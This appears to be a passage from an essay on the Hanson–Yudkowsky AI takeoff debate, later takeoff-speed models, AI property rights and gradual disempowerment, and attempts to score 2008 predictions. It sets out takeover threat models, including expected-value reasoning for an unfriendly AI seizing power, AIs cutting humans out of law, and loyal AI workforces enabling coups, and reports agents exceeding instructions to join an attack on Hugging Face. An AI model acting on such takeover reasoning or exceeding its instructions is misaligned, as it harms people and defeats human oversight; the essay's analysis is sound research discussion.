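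Yudkowsky preferred the term "winner-take-all", which he thought described the technology and not anyone's hostility. He distinguished three cases. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody could dominate, even if everyone kept their discoveries secret. It might be steep enough that one group would dominate unless they all shared their discoveries. Or it might include a sudden jump, after which one participant could take over whatever the others had agreed. He accepted that fear could be self-fulfilling in the second case, where he put nanotechnology, but he put AI in the third.

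He then imagined an AI with unfriendly values that alone had nanotechnology. If trading with people was worth 10 to it and taking over the universe was worth 1,000, it would take over. Even a 2% chance of success would be worth 20, twice as much as trading, if failing was worth nothing. But this assumes that the AI values a hundred times as much wealth a hundred times as highly. An AI that was nearly satisfied with what it could get by trading would have much less reason to gamble. It would also be discouraged if it feared that rivals would destroy it after a failed attempt.

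Hanson replied that it matters little whether the winner shoots you or starves you, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology. His warning about talk of war is sensible, but we can't tell from it which of the three cases we are in.

### The case for a benevolent ruler

Hanson disliked both total war and its possible outcome, a singleton. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. A singleton could be an AI, a world government or even a system in which people vote on the basic rules. Yudkowsky wrote in "Singletons Rule OK", on 30 November, that he found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent".

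Yudkowsky gave several reasons for wanting a singleton, a single power that could enforce rules everywhere. Without one, groups able to attack each other would spend huge amounts on defence. Without a central system of property rights, they would race to seize resources across space and use them up. And nobody could stop a cruel owner from torturing minds on private computers in a remote star system. Even if AI could not take over suddenly, he hoped emulated people would set up a constitution that prevented these things. Hanson had written about wasteful races to colonise space himself, so Yudkowsky couldn't see why Hanson disliked singletons so much.

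Hanson said he was wary mainly of the war that creating an AI that would take over the world might require. He thought announcing such a plan for your AI sounded like declaring war on everyone else, even if you meant well. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket, and said he didn't want to impose his own opinions through an AI. He wanted it to act on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, which he guessed would mean establishing better rules and then fading into the background. Hanson answered that many people would not be grateful.

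In "Not Taking Over the World", posted on 15 December, Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if somebody gave him unlimited power. He argued that doing nothing would also be a choice, because it would leave sick people sick and poor people poor. He also questioned why an AI had to be a trading partner, when its makers might be able to build one that had no feelings or interests of its own and just gave people things. Hanson compared the situation to a ring of power lying in front of a dozen people. He said he would take it if he thought he would use it better than whoever else was about to take it, and would then get advice and think very carefully before acting.

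Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on this than the phrase "total war" suggests. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a good singleton could protect people who had nothing to trade, but its makers would have to get its values right before it took power. Hanson's plan can work despite some bad values, as long as no single party becomes strong enough to ignore the law.

### Could AIs leave people out of their law?

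A balance of power among AIs might protect only the AIs. In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", Hanson argued that economists already understand how completely selfish creatures can cooperate. Such creatures might spend somewhat more on policing than people do, but a world economy could still work. Yudkowsky replied that AIs would cooperate even better, since they could watch all their investments at once and read their advisers' code. That made him fear distributed growth, because the AIs would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems."

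Guive Assadi answers this worry in *The case for AI property rights*. If a coalition of AIs seized human property, he argues, every AI would have to wonder whether it was next. Even an AI that lost nothing would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. He compares this to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth outside federal property. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, but they don't. (According to AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI laboratories the environments in which they train their models.)

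The Alaskan example is weaker than it seems because $1 trillion divided among all Americans is only about $3,000 each, and Alaskans are fellow citizens with votes and relatives in other states. In the nineteenth century the United States took most of the land of Native Americans, and this doesn't seem to have made settlers worry much about their own property. A group can steal from outsiders without frightening its own members if everyone agrees on who the outsiders are, and people and machines are easy to tell apart.

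Hanson's condition about using the same law matters because AIs would find it harder to take only from people if both owned shares in the same companies and sued each other in the same courts. Timing also matters, because AIs that had just become strong enough to seize property would gain nearly the whole economy by doing so. Later, if people owned only a thousandth of a much larger economy, the AIs would gain almost nothing by seizing their share and might not think it worth the risk.

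### Giving AIs something to lose

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly discussed whether AIs would respect human property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AIs had property of their own. They say that under current law, people and advanced AIs would probably be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. It would be like the one James Miller described between the American and Chinese militaries, except that people and AIs would each do better by permanently disabling the other. In an AXRP interview (*44*, 2025), Salib said that treating such AIs as the property of the companies that made them probably increases the risk of catastrophe.

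Salib and Goldstein propose letting sufficiently capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Many small deals would then give humans and AIs a reason to preserve the relationship. *AI Rights for Human Safety* also describes these rights as a prerequisite for further regulation of advanced AI, since a fine can't deter an AI that isn't allowed to own anything.

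Whether trade protects people from an AI may depend on interest rates. Suppose the AI would gain 100 at once by attacking people, or 6 a year by trading with them. At an interest rate of 5%, the future trade is worth 120 today, so peace is the better choice. At 10%, it is worth only 60, less than the gain from attacking. If the economy doubled every month, interest rates would be so high that the trade would be worth less than 1. Trade could then keep the peace only if its value grew about as fast as the economy. People's spending might grow that fast, but it would come from their capital, which the AI could seize. By attacking, the AI would lose only what people could make or do that it couldn't, and the value of that may not grow much.

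The proposal thus seems most promising while AIs still need people and the economy is growing at about its present pace. It also helps only if AIs can save. An emulation that spent its whole wage on its computer would have the right to own property but would own none, so it would be no less desperate than the Alices.

METR found in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had exceeded their instructions during a security test in July and joined an attack on the software company Hugging Face. This shows that telling agents what they may do doesn't reliably restrain them. But those agents owned nothing and faced no legal penalty, so the attack doesn't show whether law would restrain agents that owned property and could be punished.

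### Losing control without a coup

In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson opposed a moratorium on AI. He argued that frightened people often unite against a group by calling it dangerously different, and that they were now doing this to machines.

Hanson developed the argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post from the same spring. He suspected that progress had continued partly because people rarely saw what was coming, and that if they saw the future clearly, they might vote to stop it and then stop the next big change. Most of his respondents worried far more about AIs with different values than about human descendants with different values. They assumed their descendants would share more of their values, but he thought they couldn't explain much about why. He asked how sure they were that their descendants wouldn't kill them if culture changed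 fast enough.

One answer is that parents and children have evolved to care about each other, while an AI would care about people only if its makers managed to make it care. Hanson has a stronger argument about the loss of our values over a longer period. He had already told Yudkowsky in 2008 that he expected values to keep changing, and gave the example of emulations only mildly upset at dying when recent copies of them survived. Yudkowsky asked what good the future would contain if almost nobody in it valued what we value. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

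*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that slow, distributed growth could itself cause people to lose control permanently, without any AI breaking the law or planning to take over. The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that incentive weakens, and people's loss of influence in one area adds to their loss in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers gain wealth, which they can use to influence laws.

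This is a serious problem for Hanson because it affects the law he relied on. Owners need government courts and police to protect their property. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would depend less on its citizens, and those companies might find it easier to change property law than to break it. Hanson himself expected that nobody would enforce very large claims by unproductive owners. In countries where people vote now, they could still vote to tax the companies or buy a share in them.

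Governments that live on oil revenue already need relatively little from their citizens. Some are corrupt or repressive. Norway puts most of its oil money into a public fund, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil.

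## How later research on takeoff speeds used both sides

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated both how fast a takeoff would be and whether one project would keep the gains to itself, two questions that are easy to confuse. Many later researchers accepted Yudkowsky's claim that AI would speed up AI research, but agreed with Hanson that the change would be gradual and that many companies would share the gains.

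### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known of these later works, *Superintelligence* (2014). He opened with Hanson's growth modes and repeated the forecast that another jump like the earlier ones would leave the economy doubling about every two weeks. For the takeoff itself, though, he put economic history aside and reasoned about a single system, as Yudkowsky had, using a simple formula:

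rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power means the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from its makers or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it covers Hanson's point that the easy gains run out.

Suppose a project's staff contribute one unit of effort a year and recalcitrance stays at one. If the system can't help, it improves by one unit every year. If it adds effort equal to its own intelligence, it reaches 1.7 units after one year, 19 after three and 147 after five. In this example, the system starts doing more of the work than its makers after about eight months, a point Bostrom called the "crossover". But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to the total effort, the system improves by only one unit a year, however much it helps.

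So the formula is compatible with both Hanson's answer and Yudkowsky's. Bostrom leaned towards Yudkowsky because he thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A project might have spare hardware to expand onto, and a system that had learned to read well could quickly absorb what people had already written.

Bostrom also named three takeoff speeds. As AI Impacts reports them, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

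Bostrom treated locality as a separate question. In his terms, a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to take complete control of the world. He estimated how likely this was by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. A takeoff lasting days would fit inside either gap, so the leader would probably finish alone. A takeoff lasting decades would probably involve several projects, and Bostrom thought one of moderate length could involve either one project or several.

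This analysis uses Hanson's question about how fast innovations leak to decide whether Yudkowsky's outcome follows. The historical gaps are a rough guide at best, because the Soviet Union copied the bomb partly through spies, and a project that expected a takeoff might guard its secrets better.

### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. For each of nearly forty trends, such as the size of ships or the energy per kilogram of explosive, the researchers recorded the best performance so far and extended the earlier trend. They measured each jump by how many years of ordinary progress it had skipped. In 2020 they reported that ten events had clearly skipped more than a century of progress.

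Researchers found jumps in ten of the nearly forty technology trends they examined. The first atomic bombs skipped thousands of years of progress in explosives. Other jumps included an early transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. The researchers had deliberately looked for trends where people suspected a jump, so their sample exaggerates how common such jumps are across all technology.

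Both sides can use this, since large jumps are rare, as Hanson would expect, but do happen. A jump in one measure doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the world, though. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was a commercial failure, and nobody used it to take over the shipping industry.

### Why "slow" is still fast

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defined "slow" and "fast" takeoff by economic output instead of calendar time. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He expected a slow takeoff, and also an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

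World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even Paul Christiano's slow takeoff would mean faster world growth than any in modern history. If the eight-year doubling began in 2030 and each later doubling took half as long, the four-year doubling would end in 2042 and the one-year doubling in 2045.

| Years | Growth per year | World output at the end (2030 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030–2038 | 9% | 2 |
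| 2038–2042 | 19% | 4 |
| 2042–2044 | 41% | 8 |
| 2044–2045 | 100% | 16 |

At 3% growth, a sixteenfold increase would take about 94 years, but in this scenario it takes 15. Seven years pass from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff. People who took "slow" to mean decades of adjustment had misunderstood Christiano.

Christiano argued in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would have almost as large an effect. The worse version would therefore transform the world before the better one existed. He thought this reasoning had an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

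Christiano accepted Yudkowsky's feedback loop and expected it to end in runaway growth. But he thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it, so the loop would speed up visibly. He answered the argument from chimpanzees by saying that evolution never selected them for science or technology, so a small change could make a huge difference to those abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) compares this to a company that forgot to have a sales department and sells millions of products as soon as it opens one. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so Christiano didn't expect them to miss such easy gains.

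Christiano's gradualism differs slightly from Hanson's, whose growth modes allow a jump after a long quiet period. In 2008 Hanson forecast that the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible change. That is almost on the line between Christiano's slow and fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and whether Hanson's forecast meets that test depends on how the acceleration is spread over the three years. If the transition were as abrupt as Hanson thought farming had been, it would be fast, so Hanson may have been forecasting a fast takeoff even though he was the main opponent of a local one. AI Impacts looked for cases in which world output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only in ancient times, around the spread of farming.

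Output is also an awkward measure of AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until shortly before dominating it. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If it quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins before any four-year doubling has finished, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI's output grows at a steady rate in both cases.

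The definition also leaves open whether growth would be local, because one company could own all of the new output. Slow growth makes this less likely by giving rivals more time to copy the leader. Christiano thought plans for AGI would have to work in a world already in upheaval, whereas believers in a fast takeoff pictured a fairly normal world in which someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

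The essay was influential. A year later, *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019) asked why no established researcher had answered Christiano and AI Impacts' similar review of the arguments.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Yudkowsky answered in September 2021, first by commenting on Christiano's essay as he read it and then by arguing with him online. His institute, MIRI (2021), published the transcript that November.

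According to Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, without accelerating, until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought regulation would keep most AI products from having much economic effect. For example, a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world might end before anyone approved the car for sale.

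Yudkowsky argued that a slightly worse technology can have a far smaller effect. He said that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees, which share most of our brain design, don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that innovations with such sudden effects usually start in small fields with few investors. As these fields become valuable, they attract money and turn into industries, and progress becomes more predictable. He thought AI was already going through this change.

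Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about several historical cases. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano first judged DeepMind's Go programs to be about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then raised this to about ten after reworking the ratings. He still thought they were weak evidence about AGI, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did. He also suggested it was no accident that the atomic bomb was built by a country that spent almost as much on weapons as the rest of the world combined. He then corrected himself, since the American share of munitions spending was only about 35% and the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of munitions spending. The correction weakens his point, because a fairly small part of one country's budget paid for the largest jump anyone could name.

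Yudkowsky thought the Wright brothers' aeroplane was just as good an example. Two people led in flight despite huge spending on travel in general, because they were working on something the big spenders weren't. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view required that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the real path to AGI before someone else had spent a hundred million on it. Christiano replied that by then the whole field would have spent trillions.

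The most useful disagreement was about feedback. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. He argued that if some system could foom in a day, an earlier system could have foomed in a month and would already have done so. Yudkowsky answered with his nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows at 1.001. Christiano's argument assumes that the slower explosion was possible and that somebody would have started it. If the earlier system was below the threshold, it couldn't have exploded at any speed.

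Christiano wanted predictions that could be checked sooner. He complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming that events had surprised gradualists without saying in advance what would happen. But most of the obvious bets failed because both men expected current trends to continue in the near future. Christiano expected the revenue of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to start small and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt within two, so he had little to bet on. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano later gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10%, caused by automation, before 2045, but Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only when the world was nearly over.

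Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore each find support in ordinary news about AI. When they resumed their debate that autumn, Yudkowsky called one result an "iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. Two weeks later he said that another result, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, would refute that view if the report was true.

Christiano estimated that Nvidia sold its AI chips at a tenfold markup, and he expected competitors to erode it, so that Nvidia would lose ground to other companies involved in AI. Instead, Nvidia's revenue rose by 114% in its 2025 financial year, to about $130.5 billion. Revenue isn't the same as markup, but a company losing its lead would be unlikely to grow that fast. A leader can apparently stay ahead for years even when everyone can see how valuable its position is.

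Christiano and Yudkowsky finally agreed on a question to forecast: whether an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) from 2022 to 2025 could win gold in that contest for school students. Christiano gave this a probability under 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it over 16%. Christiano proposed that people who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if it happened, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if it didn't.

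In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had separately given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. The gold medals favour Yudkowsky's forecast, but they are evidence about how soon AI would do well at mathematics, and only weak evidence about whether a takeoff would be sudden. Two companies also reached the same score within days, which doesn't fit with one project being far ahead of the rest.

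Neither man was certain. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff. By then the argument was mostly no longer about a small secret project. Christiano later described the question still in dispute as whether a company worth $10 trillion could suddenly grow to $300 trillion. That would take about five doublings, compared with sixty in Hanson's 2008 summary of Yudkowsky's claim.

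### Feedback with an economist's inputs

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson asked whether economic growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100, a rate at which the economy would double about every two and a half years. Many standard growth models predict this if machines can replace labour well enough, because of a feedback loop in which output pays for more machines, which produce more output. Hanson had used similar reasoning in his 1998 paper on machine intelligence.

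Davidson compared this with a survey in which all the experts thought average growth in output per person was 90% likely to stay below 5% a year. He noted that few of them specialised in such long-range forecasts, and that nobody had prompted them to consider advanced AI. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. The feedback in his report runs through the whole economy, so it gives no single project a special advantage.

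In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of takeoff based on computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates it with Codex, a programming assistant. If Codex does 1% of the work of building the next AI, progress speeds up slightly. As later systems do 5% or 50% of the work, each helps build the next one faster.

The main inputs to Davidson's model are how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, how much less would be enough for one that can do 20% of them, and how quickly spending grows and chips and algorithms improve. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between the 20% AI and the 100% AI. His central guess was that the 100% AI needs ten thousand times as much computation, counting better algorithms as extra computation. He gave about even odds that takeoff would last less than three years and about a one in four chance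 that it would last less than one. At his central guess, a three-year takeoff would require effective computation to grow about 22-fold a year.

In Davidson's model, progress is smooth, as Christiano expected, but fast. The model has no sudden threshold of the kind Yudkowsky expected, although a smaller gap between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them would have much the same effect. Estimates of how strongly research feeds back on itself have changed since, but the larger omission is locality, the question of whether one project would pull ahead, because the model adds up the efforts of the whole field.

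Davidson has since given more attention to who controls the gains. In 2025 he and two colleagues described how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, for example by training a workforce of AIs to be loyal to one leader. This resembles Shulman's warning about loyal copies of emulated people. Such a takeover doesn't require one AI to outgrow the world, because the group could start with control of a leading company or a government.

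### Fast feedback in a few companies

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, combines the two traditions more openly. The fictional company at its centre, OpenBrain, is large and famous, sells its products and spends enormous sums on data centres, as Hanson would have expected. OpenBrain's AIs then take over its research, and progress speeds up much as Yudkowsky described.

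In the scenario AI 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times as fast by the start of 2027 and fifty times as fast by that autumn. Chinese government spies steal one of its models, and China's leading AI company then stays about two months behind. At fifty times the usual pace, two months equals more than eight years of progress, so a company could gain a decisive advantage without a secret breakthrough. The scenario has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the American project slows down and makes its AIs safer.

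The leader's advantage depends mostly on the fifty-fold speed-up. If experiments, chips or the remaining human tasks limited the speed-up to three times, a two-month lead would be worth only six months of progress at the normal pace, and the rivals would stay close. The scenario presents its dates as one plausible path. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that events were running somewhat behind it and gave a date of around 2030, which he called very uncertain.

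### The small team returns

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the recent record of large companies is a poor guide to where AI will end up. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models will probably not reach superintelligence. He expects a different method, closer to how the human cortex learns, to reach it with far less computing power. No one knows this method yet, but he thinks its core is fairly simple.

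Byrnes guessed that once such a system did anything impressive, researchers would need between zero and thirty more person-years to reach superintelligence, compared with the millions implied by *AI 2027*. Ten researchers could do thirty person-years of work in three years, so a small team might manage it before most people had noticed. Earlier versions would look irrelevant, as chimpanzees might have looked irrelevant to science, so there would be no profitable weaker products to give a warning. Byrnes thus revives Yudkowsky's ideas of a local takeoff and a simple core of intelligence, but he doesn't think the leap requires the AI to rewrite itself.

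Gradualists had already met a similar idea in a conversation that Christiano and colleagues published in December 2021. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked them to suppose that an undiscovered algorithm could reason about science as well as people without much computing power. He said that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the world, so he didn't see how the usual pattern of small innovations could rule it out. This is a good point, although we could still use the pattern to estimate how often researchers make such discoveries.

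Christiano had already given the main gradualist reply in his September conversation with Yudkowsky. He accepted that a new approach that improves faster could produce a giant leap. But he expected people to adopt it while it was still slightly worse than the old one, so it would overtake the old one gradually. Byrnes's scenario requires people to ignore the new approach until it is nearly finished. Whether they would depends on how useful its early versions are, which nobody can test before the method exists.

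Thirty person-years is also a small amount of work for a large competitor. If the idea leaked, a company with a thousand suitable researchers could in principle do as much in eleven days. The work probably wouldn't divide that neatly, but the company would have far more computers to run the result on. A small team would have to keep the method secret until it had a decisive advantage. If language models are by then doing much of the research at large companies, one of them might find the method first.

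## Attempts to score the 2008 predictions

The main event that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about hasn't happened yet. But they also made claims about what AI would look like before then, and there is now evidence about some of them. People disagree about who did better, partly because neither man made many forecasts that were easy to check.

### Verdicts on the arguments in 2013

The first reviewers of the ebook could judge only the arguments. Haggstrom, who leaned towards Yudkowsky, thought Hanson relied on extending past trends, while Yudkowsky combined causes to infer things nobody had seen. As a statistician, he found Hanson's growth modes unconvincing because there were few of them and he saw little reason to expect the pattern to continue.

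Haggstrom was less sure that Yudkowsky had answered Hanson's question about Engelbart. If writing is 2% of the work of research, a perfect word processor speeds up research by only about 2%, and any further gains are smaller. If thinking is 90% of the work, an AI that does it instantly speeds up research tenfold, but the other 10% then limits any further speedup. Haggstrom wondered whether the two cases differed in kind. An AI might also find ways to speed up the other 10%, but he didn't see why one couldn't argue the same about the word processor.

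The economist Bryan Caplan, who sided with Hanson in his 2013 review for Econlib, doubted superintelligence altogether. He argued that very intelligent people don't keep getting more intelligent, even if they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. A reader replied that people can't rewrite their own brains, and that a process can level off far above human ability. Both replies seem right. Caplan's first argument also looks weaker now that AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. His expectation that any change would be gradual and decentralized has held up better so far.

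### Who gets to claim a track record

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events since the debate had fit his views better than Hanson's. He thought people with Hanson's outlook had been surprised by AlphaGo and the programs that followed it.

He also made the large concession that AI had improved quickly without the recursive self-improvement he had told Hanson would make rapid gains possible, so the evidence he cited against Hanson also counted against part of his own 2008 account. As a result, he found it more plausible that the world could spend some time with AI that was at or above human level in interesting ways but not superintelligent.

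In response to claims like this, the pseudonymous writer Jotto999 proposed a standard in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Under it, forecasters should publish their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck or selective memory. Otherwise they are like a pundit who keeps warning of market trouble without giving a date and takes credit whenever prices fall. Hardly anything in the 2008 debate meets this standard. A defender of Yudkowsky fairly replied that a standard that excludes informal successes should also exclude informal failures.

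In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel collected examples of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts to discourage people from adopting his near-certainty that AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples. Two of them included dates. By 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human ability, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made these forecasts, and he has since disowned everything he wrote in those years.

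Garfinkel next turned to the debate with Hanson, where he thought Yudkowsky had been far too confident that a small team with little computing power could set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had argued from the small size of the human genome. Garfinkel accepted that ten million lines of code might be enough to produce something with a person's abilities, but thought running that code could still take an enormous amount of computing power. That is a good answer, and it fits how companies have built language models. Garfinkel also used Hanson's figure of twenty orders of magnitude, but thought his point would hold even if the figure were ten.

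One reader replied that Yudkowsky's view of sudden, local progress was about right, and cited Paul Christiano as a critic of Hanson's predictions. Christiano corrected the reader, saying that Hanson's views about when AI would arrive looked bad, but that the world looked more like Hanson's predictions on whether progress would be continuous and how widely it would spread. He added that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had been at all concrete about the speed of takeoff.

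Another reader argued that people who develop new ideas in a new field will always have a mixed record, while cautious people avoid errors by claiming little. Garfinkel later admitted that he had used the first examples that came to mind and hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's estimates. He still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

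Hanson has said less about his own record. He did not claim to have won the debate when he expressed doubts about Cyc in 2011 or replied about AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

### Seven claims from the ebook

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is the most careful attempt to score the predictions. To avoid cherry-picking, it uses only claims from the ebook. Most are claims that the two men made more than once, and all are ones on which the next fifteen years produced strong evidence. It scores each claim by whether events would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Yudkowsky or to someone who had believed Hanson.

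Five of the claims seemed fairly easy to judge. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and right that AI was likely to come before brain emulation, although the second counted for less because both men had been very uncertain about dates. Hanson was right that AIs would share what they learned, that improvements would spread between projects, and that computing power would matter a great deal.

The main example of the importance of computing power was AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the neural network boom in 2012. Its programmers wrote it to run on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. The writer thought this extra computing power mattered more than any of AlexNet's algorithms.

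The other two claims were harder to score. One was that the right architecture makes human knowledge unimportant. AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky's view, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed records of human play to get started, and language models need far more human material. The writer gave Hanson a slight advantage if language models are the better guide to future AI, but wasn't sure that they are.

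The other question was whether simple designs would work across many subjects. Yudkowsky has said he argued against Hanson that they would, pointing out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet design cars. The writer searched the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky did say in the ebook that only a few insights separated AI from human ability. But that doesn't mean the designs would be simple, since a few insights also explain how to steer a rocket, and rockets are complicated machines.

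The writer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, and that different weights could give anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. The result also depends on how the claims are divided. Whether AIs can share knowledge and whether projects can share improvements are nearly the same question, and the writer said that one mirrored the other. Counting them as one would leave each man with two of the easy claims.

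The writer concluded that forecasters should prefer ideas that have already led to successful predictions. Hanson had used economics to predict that AI designs would become more alike, while Yudkowsky's reasoning from evolution and skull size had misled him about computing power. This somewhat supports Hanson's approach. But Hanson also expected emulation to come first, partly because he could extrapolate trends in scanning and computing, and that forecast did worse than Yudkowsky's.

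The rule about strong evidence excluded anything that would show up only once AI was much more powerful, including the central question of a sudden local takeoff. The writer also skimmed the parts about the origin of life and the morality of taking over the world, and left out a list of suggestive items that might have looked like an attempt to sway the result. Yudkowsky had thought it would be hard to match people at something like biology research without a system that could also learn many other jobs, and this claim was still untested in 2023. The models that now do part of the laboratories' AI research are general, which fits his claim, though it isn't clear that Hanson disagreed.

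### How readers scored the same claims

Several readers would have given the point about sharing knowledge to Yudkowsky. The writer had cited image generators that people can merge by averaging their weights. One reader answered that this works only if the models share a starting point and much of their early training, which most language models don't. Nobody can easily copy a single fact from one model to another. But other readers pointed out that people had connected language models to separately trained vision models, and that hobbyists were already training small models on the answers of larger ones.

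These readers were partly scoring different claims. Yudkowsky was largely right that AIs would store what they learned in different forms, but mostly wrong that this would keep knowledge from spreading between them, since distillation can transfer it anyway. The claim about improvements is similarly ambiguous. Human researchers have shared methods very widely, but Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with changes an AI makes to itself.

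Readers also disagreed about computing power. One thought people in 2008 would have got further with modern research alone than with modern chips alone. Another noted that a language model can run on a laptop, even though training it takes far more computing power. The writer replied that such models were much worse than the best ones and couldn't keep learning, so they didn't support Yudkowsky's guess about running a human-level mind on a desktop computer.

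Another reader thought the writer had been too generous to Hanson, arguing that Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc shows he expected AI to need separate engineering for each skill, so he should have been astonished that one kind of network could learn so many. Hanson's supporters can reply that everything the network learned counts as content, so the verdict again depends on how we define "content".

The writer accepted some of this and tried to separate the possible meanings of "a few big insights or many small ones". If the question is whether many people make the improvements over a long time, Hanson did better. If it is whether the finished AI has an elegant design (a word the writer disliked), Yudkowsky seems to have done better. If it is whether progress comes in small steps, someone would first have to define "small".

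One reader compared all this to astrology, whose practitioners are good at writing things that later look like correct predictions. If people still argue about a prediction after its date has passed, it may not have been a forecast. That criticism seems too harsh for Cyc, where few would now defend Hanson's position, but it is reasonable for the dispute over content.

### The checkable claims in late 2026

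The table gives the claims with the chapters in which they appear, or the occasion if it was later than 2008.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | By late 2026 | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No, it holds almost no knowledge (reply to "I Heart Cyc") | Yes, and serious projects should import its facts ("I Heart Cyc") | The leading systems don't need it | Yes, for Yudkowsky |
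| Which comes first, AI or emulation? | AI, by Hanson's account ("Setting the Stage") | Probably emulation ("Setting the Stage") | AI is far ahead, and nobody is close to emulating a person | Nearly, for Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | No ("Permitted Possibilities and Locality") | Yes, once designs become standard ("Shared AI Wins") | Models learn from each other's answers, but not easily from each other's internal workings | Partly, mostly for Hanson |
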